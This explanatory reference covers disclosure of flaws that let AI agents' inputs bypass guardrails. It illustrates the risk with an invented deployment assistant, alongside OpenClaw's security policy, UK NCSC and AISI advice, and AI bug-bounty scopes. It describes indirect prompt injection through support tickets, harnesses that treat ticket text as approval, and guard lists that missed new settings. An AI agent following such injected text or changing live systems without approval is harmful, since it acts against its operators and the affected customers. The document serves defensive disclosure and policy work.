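# Reporting security flaws that let AI inputs bypass guardrails and change live systems

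## How an AI input reaches a live system, and why flaws are reported privately

Companies increasingly let language models help run their live systems. A model may propose a new server setting, publish a software release or send a command to a machine on a factory floor. Such a model is the core of an AI agent. The term has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses it in its issue brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) to mean a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks on a user's behalf.

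Agents make mistakes, and outsiders can mislead them, so the software around an agent contains guardrails, which are checks meant to stop or limit an action. A guardrail can be an approval step, a permission rule, or a sandbox, which confines a program to an environment where it can do little harm. Guardrails are software too, and they have flaws. When one fails, text that a model has produced can change a live system without anyone's consent.

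Someone who finds such a flaw usually tells the software's maintainers privately, gives them time to fix it, and then publishes. Security professionals call this coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated disclosures since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*, so the practice is far older than language models.

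### From a support ticket to a production server

This reference uses one invented example throughout. A company runs a deployment assistant, an agent that reads customers' support tickets and may propose changes to the configuration of the company's servers. If a customer complains that large uploads fail, the assistant might propose a higher size limit. An employee must approve each change before it reaches production, the servers that customers use. A small open-source project maintains the assistant's software, which many other companies also run. Then somebody discovers that the text of a ticket can lead to a change that nobody approved.

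The path starts with a ticket. Anyone with a customer account can write one, and the company does not control its contents. The assistant's software combines the ticket with the developers' instructions and sends them to the model as a single text. The model responds with a request to change a setting, which has no effect until other software acts on it. This request is an example of model-driven input, which is any text, command or tool request that a model produces and other software acts on.

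A harness is the software around a model that supplies its prompts, keeps its memory of earlier steps and turns its output into actions. Because an agent's actions pass through the harness, the Frontier Model Forum regards it as a natural place for monitoring and enforcement. The assistant's harness should hold the request in a queue until a person approves it, and this wait is the guardrail. After approval, the harness applies the change to the live system with a credential, such as a secret token that the production servers accept. In this design the servers check only the token, so nothing else stops a request that gets past the queue with a valid token.

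Something can go wrong at every stage, and who can fix it depends on the stage. The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility among model developers, deployers who put agents into service, suppliers of tools and harnesses, third parties whose services agents use, and users. For the deployment assistant, the division is roughly as follows.

| Stage | A possible failure | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
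| Outside content | A ticket contains instructions aimed at the model | The company, by limiting which tickets the assistant reads |
| Model | The model follows those instructions and proposes a harmful change | The model's developer, in part, through training |
| Harness | The harness accepts a sentence in the ticket as a record of approval | The project that maintains the assistant |
| Guardrail | One type of change skips the queue, or staff approve one change and the harness applies another | The project that maintains the assistant |
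| Credential | The token permits much more than the assistant's job requires | The company that issued the token |
| Live change | No log or alert shows the change, and it stays in place for weeks | The company, with logging support from the project |

The later stages largely determine the damage. The Frontier Model Forum compares the same attack on two agents. The agent in a tight sandbox with few permissions does little harm, while the one with broad access to files and stored credentials can leak data or make unauthorised changes.

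### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and trust boundaries

A ticket that steers the assistant is an example of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions placed in content it reads, against the wishes of its user or operator. The injection is direct when the attacker types the instructions into the system, and indirect when the attacker puts them in a web page, a document or, as here, a ticket that the system later processes.

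In SQL injection, a similar attack on databases, text from a web form runs as a database command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the text apart so that the database cannot execute the text. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that no equivalent protection exists for language models. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process distinguishes instructions from other content. Developers can make attacks less likely to succeed by training models to prioritise the operator's instructions, labelling outside content, or trying to detect attacks. Filters that block known phrases are less effective, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

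David C therefore prefers to regard the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a component with high privileges that an outsider with low privileges gets to act on their behalf. The deployment assistant fits this description because it can change production and the customer cannot. One remedy he cites, from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is to reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under this rule, the assistant should have no more power over production than the customer has while it reads that customer's ticket.

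A jailbreak gets a model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. People often confuse it with prompt injection, as Willison (2024) complained. In Willison's definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* preserves, prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted and untrusted text, whereas a jailbreak attacks the safety filters inside the model. An employee who coaxes the assistant into writing something offensive has jailbroken the model but has not changed the production servers.

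The ticket flaw is a security matter because it crosses a trust boundary, a line between parties or components with different rights that only authorised actions may cross. The assistant has at least two such boundaries. The first is between customers and the company, and untrusted text crosses it routinely because the assistant's job is to read tickets. The approval step guards the second, which is between the assistant, which may propose changes, and the production servers, which should change only with a person's approval.

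### A bad proposal and an unapproved change

Suppose a ticket leads the model to propose switching off the login check on an administrator's page. If a staff member reads the proposal and rejects it, the model has performed badly, but the approval step has worked. If she approves it without reading it, the change has the required approval, and the weakness is in the oversight. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people who click through such requests may create only the illusion of oversight. If the approval screen described the change wrongly, the fault is in the software, because she agreed to a different change from the one that was made.

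If the harness applies the change without approval, the guardrail has failed, and this is the type of flaw this reference covers. The flaw doesn't require an attacker, because an unintentional error by the model would reach production by the same route.

One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine replacing the model with a program that always makes the worst possible proposal, then ask whether the approval step would still hold. David C similarly asks designers to assume that the worst outcome of prompt injection is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

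The distinction also affects what a maintainer can promise. *Securing AI*, an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that predates today's agents, concluded that patches for flaws in machine-learning models often fix them only partly and reduce the model's performance. It recommended expecting slower and imperfect fixes and relying more on mitigations. An approval step, by contrast, is ordinary code that a programmer can often repair completely. The Frontier Model Forum calls such checks deterministic, and distinguishes them from probabilistic controls such as classifiers, which catch only a share of attacks. Its most elaborate example is CaMeL, a design that converts the user's command into code in a restricted language and runs it in an interpreter that tracks where each piece of data came from, so that outside text cannot silently take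 over the command. Reports about deterministic checks matter because the checks protect a system only if they are implemented correctly.

### How coordinated disclosure works

CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. In the example, the policy is that no change is made without approval. The person who discovers the flaw is the finder, and usually also the reporter, who notifies the maintainer. CERT/CC calls the maintainer the vendor, a term that covers anyone who creates or maintains the product. The companies that run the assistant are deployers.

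The finder sends the maintainer a private report. The maintainer checks that the flaw is real, decides how urgent it is compared with other work, and develops and tests a fix, which the finder may try out. Meanwhile, both keep the details private under an embargo. When the fix is ready, they publish an advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw, the affected versions and the remedy. Deployers' servers remain exposed until they install the new version. CERT/CC describes the process as one in which every participant keeps asking what they should do in response to what they know, and who else needs to know what, and when. The process ends when no one needs to do anything more or tell anyone else.

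Sometimes a coordinator joins them, an outside body such as CERT/CC that finds contacts, verifies claims or settles disputes. If the approval code came from a library that five other products also use, the finder would have six maintainers to notify, and a coordinator could take over much of that work. But CERT/CC warns that the chance of a broken embargo "grows dramatically" with each added party.

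A chronology from the University of Fribourg names RFPolicy, which a hacker known as Rain Forest Puppy published in June 2000, as the first attempt to formalise disclosure to a maintainer. It encouraged the finder and the maintainer to work towards a joint announcement with a patch, and let the finder decide how much technical detail to release. Christey and Wysopal (2002), in *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, set out duties for each side from notification to follow-up. By "responsible" they meant a formal, repeatable process, but the word can also suggest that anyone who chooses otherwise is irresponsible. Wysopal later called it "too loaded", and Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) quotes him in explaining why the company had dropped it.

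As vendors generally understood responsible disclosure, the finder of a flaw told only the vendor until a patch existed. In *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), Microsoft renamed the practice and changed it slightly. Under the new definition, the finder may report the flaw through a coordinator, and the finder and vendor may publish details before a fix if attacks have already begun.

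### The dispute over secrecy

Flaws are reported privately because, CERT/CC reasons, publishing a flaw that has no remedy can give attackers the advantage until one arrives. Microsoft claimed in 2010 that ten years of experience had shown that exploitation becomes significantly more likely once details are public. Microsoft had an interest in private reporting and gave no figures, but the reasoning applies with some force to the deployment assistant. An attacker would need only a ticket form and the right words, and every company running the software would be open to the same approach on the same day.

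Schneier (2007) argues against secrecy in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*. He says it wrongly assumes that attackers cannot find flaws by themselves and that companies will spend money to fix flaws nobody knows about. Users bear most of the harm from a vulnerability, so a vendor has little reason to hurry until publicity makes the flaw a problem for the vendor too. He says vendors ignored private reports for years, dismissed partial announcements as "theoretical", and sometimes threatened researchers with legal action. He accepts that telling vendors before the public is a good idea, but only while publication remains a credible threat.

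Evidence from the period gives him some support. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) used records from CERT/CC and the SecurityFocus database and found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch. Instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. These figures measure how vendors responded, not what attackers did in the meantime. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) found mixed results on attacks. Attacks on secret vulnerabilities rose slowly until publication and then fell rapidly, which counts against secrecy. Yet a patch for a previously unknown vulnerability set off a spike in attacks, presumably because attackers could use the patch to locate the flaw. Both studies are twenty years old and concern conventional software,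 so their figures should not be applied to AI agents.

Handling flaws in public may also produce better repairs. Linux kernel developers prefer to handle most bugs this way, according to *Security bugs* in the kernel documentation, because a small closed group may overlook legitimate uses of the code and has less capacity to test. The two people who privately repair the assistant's approval queue could easily miss a second way to bypass it.

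CERT/CC's *Why Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures?* cites earlier Carnegie Mellon research that found neither permanent secrecy nor instant publication to be best for society. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* includes an intermediate option, limited disclosure, which tells users enough to protect themselves but withholds technical details that would help an attacker. In coordinated disclosure, the maintainer learns of the flaw first and publication is expected to follow, often by a deadline. However, a private report about the coding agent Cline went unanswered, which suggests that Schneier's worry still applies.

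### Flaws that AI tools discover

Researchers now also use AI models to search source code for bugs. Their reports have strained the Linux kernel's private security list, which Linus Torvalds called "almost entirely unmanageable" in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux…*. Many researchers had run the same tools on the same code and reported the same bugs. That month, Tarreau (2026) proposed a patch to the kernel's *Documentation* that would require anyone who identified a bug with AI assistance to treat it as public, and the project has since adopted the rule.

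This rule concerns how someone found a flaw, whereas the deployment assistant's flaw belongs here because of what can trigger it. For example, an AI tool may find a device-driver memory error that has nothing to do with agents, and a person reading code may find that tickets can bypass the approval queue.

The two overlap when someone uses an AI tool to search the assistant's source code and it finds the bypass. An embargo gives maintainers time to fix a flaw only if few other people know of it, and the kernel's security team reports that when bugs are found with AI, several researchers find them at once, often on the same day. Even so, the kernel's rule keeps the reproducer, the means of triggering the bug, out of public view. Maintainers of other projects may prefer a private report whatever tool the finder used, and the project's security policy is the place to say so.

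## What a security policy should contain

A security policy is a project's published rules for reporting flaws, and many projects keep it in a file named SECURITY.md beside their code. Finders read it to learn where to send a report and how they may test. Maintainers use it to decide which reports deserve their time and to explain why they closed a report.

A short policy is enough for much software, because few people would dispute that one customer should not read another's files. What counts as a flaw in the deployment assistant is easier to dispute, because its developers want customers' tickets to influence the model and want the model to propose changes to production. Only the project can state when that influence becomes a security flaw.

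### What AI companies publish

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), Piao, Woods and Li of the University of Edinburgh examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They took the vendors from product lists by the market-research firm Gartner, covering nine categories that range from model providers to coding assistants and data-science platforms. They excluded companies that merely put a chatbot on their website or sell AI consulting. For each vendor, they searched security.txt files (a standard way for websites to publish a security contact), three bug-bounty platforms and ordinary search engines, then checked the vendor's own site.

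The study found no reporting channel at 96 of the vendors, or 36%. Another 21 gave only an email address or similar contact. About 16% had a policy but paid no rewards, and 40% ran a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports. Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI risks in their policies, though the share was 48% among model providers.

Piao and colleagues compared the 168 documents they collected using a 15-element framework, which they extended from an older one with 12 elements. They added response commitments and contact channels, and separated safe harbour from other legal terms. Safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against research that follows the rules. The table gives the share of policies with each element.

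| Element | Policies that do not mention AI | Policies that mention AI |
|---|---|---|
| Contact channel | 100% | 100% |
| General statement by the company | 92% | 100% |
| Instructions for submitting a report | 76% | 79% |
| How the company sets rewards | 56% | 69% |
| Prohibited actions | 51% | 60% |
| Rules on disclosure | 50% | 56% |
| Products in scope | 49% | 88% |
| Types of flaw accepted | 42% | 56% |
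| Types of flaw rejected | 41% | 79% |
| Rules of engagement for testing | 39% | 73% |
| Products out of scope | 38% | 50% |
| Legal compliance requirements | 36% | 46% |
| Response commitments | 31% | 65% |
| Restrictions on who may take part | 28% | 38% |
| Safe harbour | 18% | 67% |

Policies that mention AI are more complete, and the gap is widest for safe harbour, followed by products in scope. This doesn't show that adding a paragraph about AI improves the rest of a policy. Piao and colleagues think it unsurprising that companies with more advanced policies were also more likely to mention AI. The 168 documents also include the 21 bare contacts, which presumably lower the figures in the middle column.

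Policies that mention AI are about as likely to include rules on disclosure as policies that don't. Of those that mention AI, 44% have no such rules, so a finder who reports a flaw to one of these vendors may not know when they can publish it.

The data end in August 2025, and the shares may well have changed since, because vendors were revising their policies quickly by then. Piao and colleagues counted 205 AI-related changes at 46 vendors since 2018, and at least twenty companies made one in 2024.

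### What each part must settle

A private contact is the only element that every policy in the Edinburgh sample includes. When a model can change live systems, it is harder to decide whose contact to list, because the model, the harness and the servers may belong to three organisations. Piao and colleagues recommend that a vendor whose product relies on someone else's model either forward reports to the model's provider or disclose which AI services it uses and direct finders to those services. ClawSuite, a web application that works with the AI assistant OpenClaw, has a simple version of this in its *Security Policy*, which refers finders to OpenClaw for flaws in OpenClaw's own gateway. The deployment assistant's policy should likewise direct reports about an overly powerful server token to the company that issued it.

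The supported versions section should list the releases the maintainers will fix. Small projects often support few releases. ComfyUI-OpenClaw's *Security Policy*, for example, limits security updates to the latest version. This saves the maintainers work, but a company on an older release must accept every other change in the new one to get the fix. The policy should also state which configurations the project supports, because a version number doesn't fully describe an agent. Two companies may run the same release of the deployment assistant with different models, and one may have switched off approval for minor changes.

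The documented guardrails are the most important part of a security policy. CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability refers to an explicit or implicit security policy, and if the policy remains implicit, the finder and the maintainer will argue about it in every report. Each guardrail should be specific enough for a finder to test, such as "no change reaches production until an authorised employee approves it" rather than "the assistant handles tickets safely".

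It is also better to document a guard's intended result than its mechanism. An advisory from OpenClaw describes a guard meant to stop the model from changing protected settings. The guard relied on a hand-maintained list of forbidden settings, but the software gained new settings that nobody added to the list. A model influenced by prompt injection could then make lasting changes to command execution, network behaviour and other sensitive areas. If the maintainers had promised only to block the settings on the list, they could have argued that the guard worked. They treated the gap as a vulnerability, and in version 2026.4.23 they replaced the list with one of permitted settings, so that the guard refuses changes to any others.

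A policy should state which products and which kinds of flaw it covers. The UK's NCSC, for example, limits its disclosure policy to vulnerabilities in its web domain. The kinds of flaw are harder to define for agents. Piao and colleagues cite a vendor that accepts certain AI reports only if the model's output changes a victim's account or data, a rule that would suit the deployment assistant. ClawSuite explicitly includes approval and human-in-the-loop controls in its scope. Other vendors leave finders to guess whether AI flaws are covered. Cursor, which makes AI coding software, had patched a flaw that let prompt injection run arbitrary code, yet its policy did not mention AI vulnerabilities.

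Evidence requirements must allow for a model that responds differently each time. A finder who sees one unapproved change in twenty attempts may have found a real flaw, and should report both numbers. If the fault is in an ordinary check such as the approval queue, the finder can often test it without the model by passing a fixed request to the harness. The result should then be the same every time, and the maintainer does not need the same model to reproduce it.

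Testing rules state where a finder may experiment, but some are too vague to follow. Piao and colleagues quote one that prohibits any action that could potentially harm the vendor's language-model systems, which a nervous finder could read as a ban on testing guardrails at all. A project whose software runs on other companies' servers can permit tests of its code, but it cannot give permission on behalf of those companies. It can also offer safe harbour by promising not to sue, but a company whose production servers a finder has changed can still decide to sue.

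Response commitments in the Edinburgh sample ranged from "within 90 days" to "as soon as possible". A single deadline helps little unless the policy says what will happen by then. A finder needs to know when a person will acknowledge the report, when the maintainers will decide whether they accept it, and when they expect to release a fix. The policy should also give a date or event after which the finder may publish, and say who writes the advisory.

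### OpenClaw's policy

OpenClaw is a personal AI assistant that runs on users' devices and connects to their messaging services. Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). By late August 2026, it had about 388,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity. Its agents can run commands, edit files and send messages, so a failed guardrail can have immediate consequences.

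OpenClaw received 1,309 security advisories on GitHub between 10 January and 30 April 2026, according to its blog post *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*. The maintainers had published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 rated critical, they had closed 95. Because the maintainers were judging reports about their own software, these figures are better evidence of the workload than of the quality of the reports. The post describes the policy as a response to that workload, meant to help maintainers distinguish real boundary violations from expected behaviour and to give them something to point to when they close a report.

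OpenClaw's *Security Policy* has grown quickly, from 4.6 KiB at version 2026.2.15 to 7.1 KiB at version 2026.2.22. An undated mirror copy, presumably later, is 14 KiB. The details below come from that copy, so anyone about to report a flaw should check the current file in the project's repository.

OpenClaw requires eight items in a report: a title, a severity assessment, the impact, the affected component, steps to reproduce the flaw, a demonstration of its impact, the environment and advice on how to fix it. Reports without reproduction steps, demonstrated impact or a suggested fix go to the back of the queue. The policy then lists what a finder should include for the fastest handling:

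- the exact file, function and lines at fault in a current revision
- the version tested
- a working demonstration against the latest release or the latest code
- an impact that crosses one of OpenClaw's documented trust boundaries
- for an exposed secret, proof that it belongs to OpenClaw or opens its systems
- a statement that the flaw does not depend on hostile operators sharing one installation
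- an explanation of why none of the exclusions applies

The maintainers may close a report that lacks any of these. The demonstration and the named boundary are good requirements because they make the finder show that something failed. The suggested fix is a weaker filter, since a language model can write a plausible fix as easily as it can write the report. OpenClaw's trust page defends the requirement as a way to exclude scanner results that nobody has understood. The request for exact lines suits a researcher who reads source code, but a customer who noticed that her ticket had changed a production server could not meet it, even though her report might be the most important one that month.

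The policy also lists nine kinds of reports that the maintainers see often and usually close without changing code. In OpenClaw's terms, the gateway is the central program that controls the agents, and an operator is someone with authenticated access to it.

| Pattern | Why OpenClaw closes it |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection alone | The injected text crosses no security boundary |
| A local command feature reported as remote injection | The operator is meant to have the feature |
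| An authorised user's local action reported as privilege escalation | OpenClaw trusts that user to act on the machine |
| One user of a shared gateway can see or do what another can | OpenClaw does not promise to separate users of one gateway |
| A setting that can make the software hang | Only a trusted operator can enter it |
| A missing header that enforces encrypted web connections | The default installation is reachable only from the same machine |
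| Missing signature checks on messages from Slack | The software already verifies them with a signing secret |
| Missing signature checks on messages from Discord | The project does not use the route in question |
| Scanner results for old or nonexistent code, or with no working demonstration | The finder has not shown a flaw in the current software |

A longer list of exclusions repeats several of these and adds others, including exposing the software to the public internet, using it in ways the documentation advises against, attacks that need write access to trusted local files, and options whose names begin with "dangerous". It also excludes reports that commands run directly on the host machine when the sandbox is off, because that is the documented default.

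Most of these exclusions follow from the assumption that each gateway serves one trusted operator. The policy treats the model as untrustworthy and places the security boundaries in authentication, tool permissions, sandboxing, command approvals, and trust in the host and its configuration. Under these rules, an unapproved change by the deployment assistant would count as a security flaw, but a bad proposal would not. OpenClaw applies the same reasoning to plugins, which it treats as trusted code. Another version of the file requires a report about a plugin to show a boundary bypass, not just malicious behaviour by a plugin that the operator chose to install.

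The policy is less clear about approvals. It lists them among the security boundaries, but elsewhere calls them guardrails that reduce accidental commands and says they do not separate one user from another. These statements are compatible, because a boundary is crossed when outside text gets a command past an approval, but not when two operators can approve each other's commands. However, a finder has to read closely to see this, and a policy should not require that for its most important guardrail.

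The policy refers finders to the trust page for full instructions, but that page is harder to reconcile with the policy. In May 2026, the page covered the whole ecosystem and declared that "Nothing is out of scope." The policy has an "Out of Scope" heading, which a line history of OpenClaw's file seems to date to 30 January. The most likely explanation is that the two use "scope" in different senses. The page lists the parts of the project that its security programme will examine, including apps, plugins and the maintainers' own procedures, while the policy lists claims that the maintainers will not treat as vulnerabilities. A finder who reads only the page could still spend a week on a report that the policy excludes.

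The policy rules out any budget for paid reports, while the trust page offers to consider bounties for serious findings case by case. Only the trust page includes a promise not to take legal action against good-faith research and a table of response times. For a critical flaw, OpenClaw aims to respond within 24 hours, assess the report within 48 hours and fix the flaw within seven days. For a medium one, the targets are five, 14 and 90 days.

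The most serious conflict is over whether commands need approval. According to the trust page, OpenClaw by default refuses any command that is not on a list of permitted ones and asks the user. OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, part of its documentation as of September 2026, says that commands run on the host without an approval prompt by default, and that this is intentional. A finder who saw a command run without approval on a fresh installation could not tell from the two pages whether it was a serious flaw or normal behaviour. The documentation is probably the better guide, because the copy is newer and it agrees with the policy's exclusion for commands on the host. The default may also have changed between the two copies.

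OpenClaw's documentation has its own short reporting instructions. Finders should send an email and should not publish until the project has fixed the flaw. The instructions set no limit on the embargo, although the fix targets on the trust page give finders some idea of how long it will last. OpenClaw would do better to put the rules in one dated document and have the other pages refer to it.

### UK advice on safeguard bypasses

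OpenClaw's policy deals with flaws in code. In their joint post *From bugs to bypasses*, Britain's NCSC and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's AI safety and security research body, consider whether the same methods can work for safeguards on AI models. As quoted by Parsons (2026) in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, the post counts as safeguards both changes to the model, such as training it to refuse requests, and external tools such as classifiers. People can bypass these safeguards through jailbreaks, agent hijacking and indirect prompt injection. The advice therefore covers more than failed approval steps, and much of it concerns defences that developers cannot repair completely.

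According to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, the agencies discuss two types of programme, Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes and Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes. Before opening either, a developer must have mature security management and a working disclosure process, or it may mishandle the reports it receives. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* adds that the developer should first review its own safeguards and fix the weaknesses it finds. Otherwise it would presumably spend money or time on outsiders' reports of problems that its own staff could have caught.

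Once the programme opens, participants need a clearly defined scope so that they know what counts as success. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing the evidence. The agencies also warn that a programme does not automatically make a model safer, and that handling the reports may take considerable effort. OpenClaw had 1,309 advisories in less than four months, which gives some idea of the possible workload.

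The advice is expert judgement, drawn from the NCSC's disclosure toolkit and research and from AISI's experience of testing safeguards and judging a public competition to attack AI agents. The agencies say more research is needed on what incentives participants need, how public a programme should be, and how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing where the system is in use. The last question applies to the deployment assistant, because the same skipped approval might change an upload limit at one company and disable a login check at another.

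A small project should publish a security contact at once, even if its procedures are not yet mature, because people will find flaws whether or not it has invited them to look. Piao and colleagues recommend that even companies without a formal process publish an email address for reports. The project should invite people to attack its guardrails only after the maintainers have tried it themselves and can handle the response.

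Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that people who discover jailbreaks still have no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies, even though the companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it.

### A model policy for the deployment assistant

The policy below is an original example for the small open-source project that maintains the assistant. Its time limits are estimates of what a few part-time maintainers could meet.

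> *Contact.* Report suspected flaws privately through the form in the code repository, or by email to the security address. Do this even if you found the flaw with an AI tool. If a company's live system is at risk now, contact that company as well.

A second reporting route helps when the first fails or only one maintainer watches it. The sentence on AI tools departs from the Linux kernel's rule that such findings are already public, because an attacker could exploit this software through an ordinary ticket form. The last sentence is needed because the project cannot switch off an assistant on someone else's servers. According to Professional Security Magazine's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, the NCSC's interim advice on agents is that organisations should always be able to halt an agent immediately when someone reports an incident.

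> *Supported versions.* The maintainers fix flaws in the latest two releases when they are run with approval switched on for all changes. They also want reports of flaws in older releases that you think may affect the supported ones.

Supporting two releases gives companies some time to upgrade without committing the project to maintaining years of old code. Under the clause, a company that has disabled approval cannot report its absence as a flaw. Finders do not have to prove that an old flaw persists, because the maintainers can check that more easily.

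> *Guardrails.* No change reaches production until an authorised employee approves it. The software applies exactly the change that the employee saw. Nothing in a ticket or the model's output can count as approval or alter who may approve changes.

The maintainers will judge reports against these promises. The second covers an approval screen that describes a change wrongly, and a change that no longer matches the approved one when it reaches the servers. The third rules out a harness that accepts a sentence in a ticket as a record of approval. None of the promises depends on a list of forbidden settings, so they still apply when the software gains new settings.

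> *Scope.* A report is in scope if the software breaks one of these promises, whether the cause is an attack, a model's mistake or an ordinary bug. Offensive text and bad proposals still awaiting approval are out of scope. Reports of excessive server permissions should go to the company that granted them.

The maintainers judge a report by whether the system broke a security promise, so they don't need to determine whether an attacker or a mistake caused the failure. They exclude bad proposals because the approval step exists to catch them. This clause neither accepts nor rejects prompt injection as a category, which avoids arguments over whether a report counts as prompt injection.

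> *Evidence.* Your report should include the version, the model, the relevant settings, the promise that failed, the steps you took and evidence of the resulting change. If the result varies, it should also include how many attempts you made and how many succeeded. Suggesting a fix is optional.

Like OpenClaw, the maintainers ask for a demonstration so they can tell working flaws from guesses. They do not ask for file names and line numbers, because someone who sees only the ticket form could not supply them. If they begin to receive more invented reports than they can handle, they may have to make this clause stricter.

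> *Testing.* Researchers may test on their own installation, using invented tickets and a server that nobody depends on. They may test on a company's system only with its written permission. They must stop once they have shown one harmless change made without approval.

Anyone can install open-source software, so few finders need to test on a live system. One harmless change is enough to prove that the approval step failed, and a more damaging one would add little evidence.

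> *Response.* A maintainer will acknowledge your report within three working days. Within 14 days, the maintainers will tell you whether they accept it and, if so, when they expect to release a fix. They will then update you every 14 days.

The clause sets a separate limit for each step, so the finder can tell which one is late. It commits the project to estimating the repair time rather than meeting a fixed deadline, because some flaws are much harder to fix than others. OpenClaw's promise to respond to critical reports within 24 hours would be better for finders, but a project without weekend staff would soon break it.

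> *Safe harbour.* The maintainers will not take legal action against anyone who follows this policy in good faith. They cannot make this promise on behalf of companies that run the software.

The second sentence may discourage a few people, but without it a finder could mistake the project's promise for a company's permission and face serious legal trouble.

> *Publication.* The maintainers will publish an advisory when they release a fix, and will credit you unless you prefer otherwise. You may publish after 90 days if there is no fix, or earlier if attacks have begun or the maintainers have not replied within 30 days. The maintainers ask that you tell them before you publish and leave out details that would help an attacker.

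The 90-day limit addresses Schneier's objection to secrecy by giving the finder a date after which they can publish, and it still leaves the maintainers time to repair the software. The limit is shorter if the maintainers don't respond, because an embargo is of little use when nobody is working on the flaw.

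## Deciding whether a finding is a vulnerability

A finder who sees the deployment assistant do something alarming must decide whether to report it as a security flaw, and the maintainers must then decide whether it is one. It can help both to ask whose input it was, which documented guardrail should have applied, whether an unauthorised action followed, and who was affected.

### The four questions

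The source of the input matters because some people are authorised to change production. An administrator who gets the assistant to raise the upload limit gains no new power, but a customer who does the same through a ticket does. The model is no more authorised than the customer to change production, so a change it makes by mistake is as unauthorised as one an attacker induced.

The finder should identify the guardrail by naming the guarantee that the software failed to meet, such as the rule in the assistant's model policy that an authorised employee approves every change. If a project has documented nothing, the finder has to rely on an implicit guarantee, such as a setting labelled "read only", though maintainers can dispute an implicit guarantee more easily.

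Something counts as an unauthorised action only if it changes a system, and a model's output sometimes describes actions that never happened. Microsoft said its 2026 bounty programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot typically pays nothing for reports in which the model only simulates running code. For the deployment assistant, proof of a change comes from the server's configuration or logs, not from the model's output.

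Asking who was affected separates harm to other people from harm to oneself. Somebody who talks an assistant into deleting their own files has usually found nothing that an attacker could use. But careful finders test on their own installations, where nobody else can be harmed, so they should ask who would be affected on an ordinary installation. For the assistant, that means the company and its customers.

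A finding is a vulnerability if input from someone with no right to make a change can bypass a guardrail and cause that change, harming another person, even if no one has been harmed yet.

### Four outcomes of one ticket

In the earlier example, a ticket leads the model to propose switching off the login check on an administrator's page. The table applies the questions to four possible outcomes.

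| What happened next | Did the approval step work? | Who was affected? | Is it a vulnerability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee refused the proposal | Yes | Nobody | No |
| The ticket misled an employee, who approved the proposal | Yes, if the screen described the change accurately | The company and its customers | Only if the screen was wrong |
| The harness made the change without approval | No | The company and its customers | Yes |
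| The harness made the change because the operator had switched approval off | It was not in use | The company and its customers | Usually not |

The hardest case is one in which the ticket misleads the employee, perhaps by claiming that an engineer has already tested the change. If the screen clearly shows that the login check will be switched off and she approves anyway, the software has worked as promised, because the project promised that changes would require approval and cannot guarantee good judgement. The company may need better training or a second approver. But if the screen shows only a summary written by the model, and the summary leaves out the login check, she never saw the change that the software applied. A maintainer can settle most such cases by asking whether a careful employee could have told from the screen what would happen.

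If the operator has switched approval off, the maintainers need to know who did it and what the software showed that person. An administrator who read an accurate warning has accepted the risk on the company's behalf. Microsoft takes a similar view in its Copilot bounty programme, which typically pays nothing for flaws caused by a user's configuration or by the insecure design of an agent that a user built.

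Some versions of this case are still vulnerabilities because the operator did not choose what happened. A ticket might have caused the assistant to switch off its own approval step. The operator might have waived approval for "minor changes" without knowing that the software counted a change to the login check as minor. An upgrade might have reset the option without notice.

### What the major programmes accept

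Large AI companies apply similar tests in their bug bounties but use different names for the result. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced Google's dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. Its top category, "rogue actions", covers attacks that change a victim's account or data. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of such attacks on flagship products, such as the Gemini apps or the AI features in Google Search, and up to $15,000 for those on standard products, which include the coding agent Jules. Reports of sensitive data theft earn at most $15,000 in either tier. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* adds that outstanding reports can earn up to $30,000.

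SecurityWeek also reports that prompt injections are out of scope, along with jailbreaks and alignment issues. Taken literally, this would rule out many of the attacks for which Google pays most, because prompt injection is an obvious way to make an agent change someone else's account. The exclusion probably concerns people who inject instructions into their own sessions, because Google drew the line there in the programme's predecessor. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded jailbreaks in a user's own session but accepted injections that the victim could not see and that changed the victim's account or assets. They also accepted injections into tools whose responses determine decisions that directly affect victims.

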